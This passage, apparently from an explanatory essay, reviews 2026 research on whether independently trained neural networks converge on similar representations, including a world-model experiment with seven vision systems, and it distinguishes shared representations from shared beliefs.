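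Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the global trend, because the researchers applied it to the highest score over many layers of each network. Whether models converge globally is therefore still an open question. Shi and colleagues also find that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of similarity reliably appear between independently trained models, so a model's goals could affect how it represents the world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to.

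Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions. They combined the same kind of predictor with seven different vision systems and trained each combination in five simulated environments, including a maze and a rope task. Six of the vision systems were transformers, a common type of neural network, and the seventh was ResNet, an older design. In most environments, the predictors that used the two transformers from outside the reference model's family became more like the reference model over ten rounds of training. The predictor that used ResNet stayed different.

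This similarity usually fell when training began and then often recovered as the predictors learned, so they didn't simply inherit it from their vision systems. But every predictor had the same objective and learned from recorded actions instead of choosing its own. The experiment therefore resembles Blackwell and Dubins's setting more than the case of A and B.

Similar representations also don't guarantee similar beliefs. Two models could group photographs of rock in exactly the same way, yet one could put the chance of finding ore in a particular kind of rock at 0.2 and the other at 0.8.
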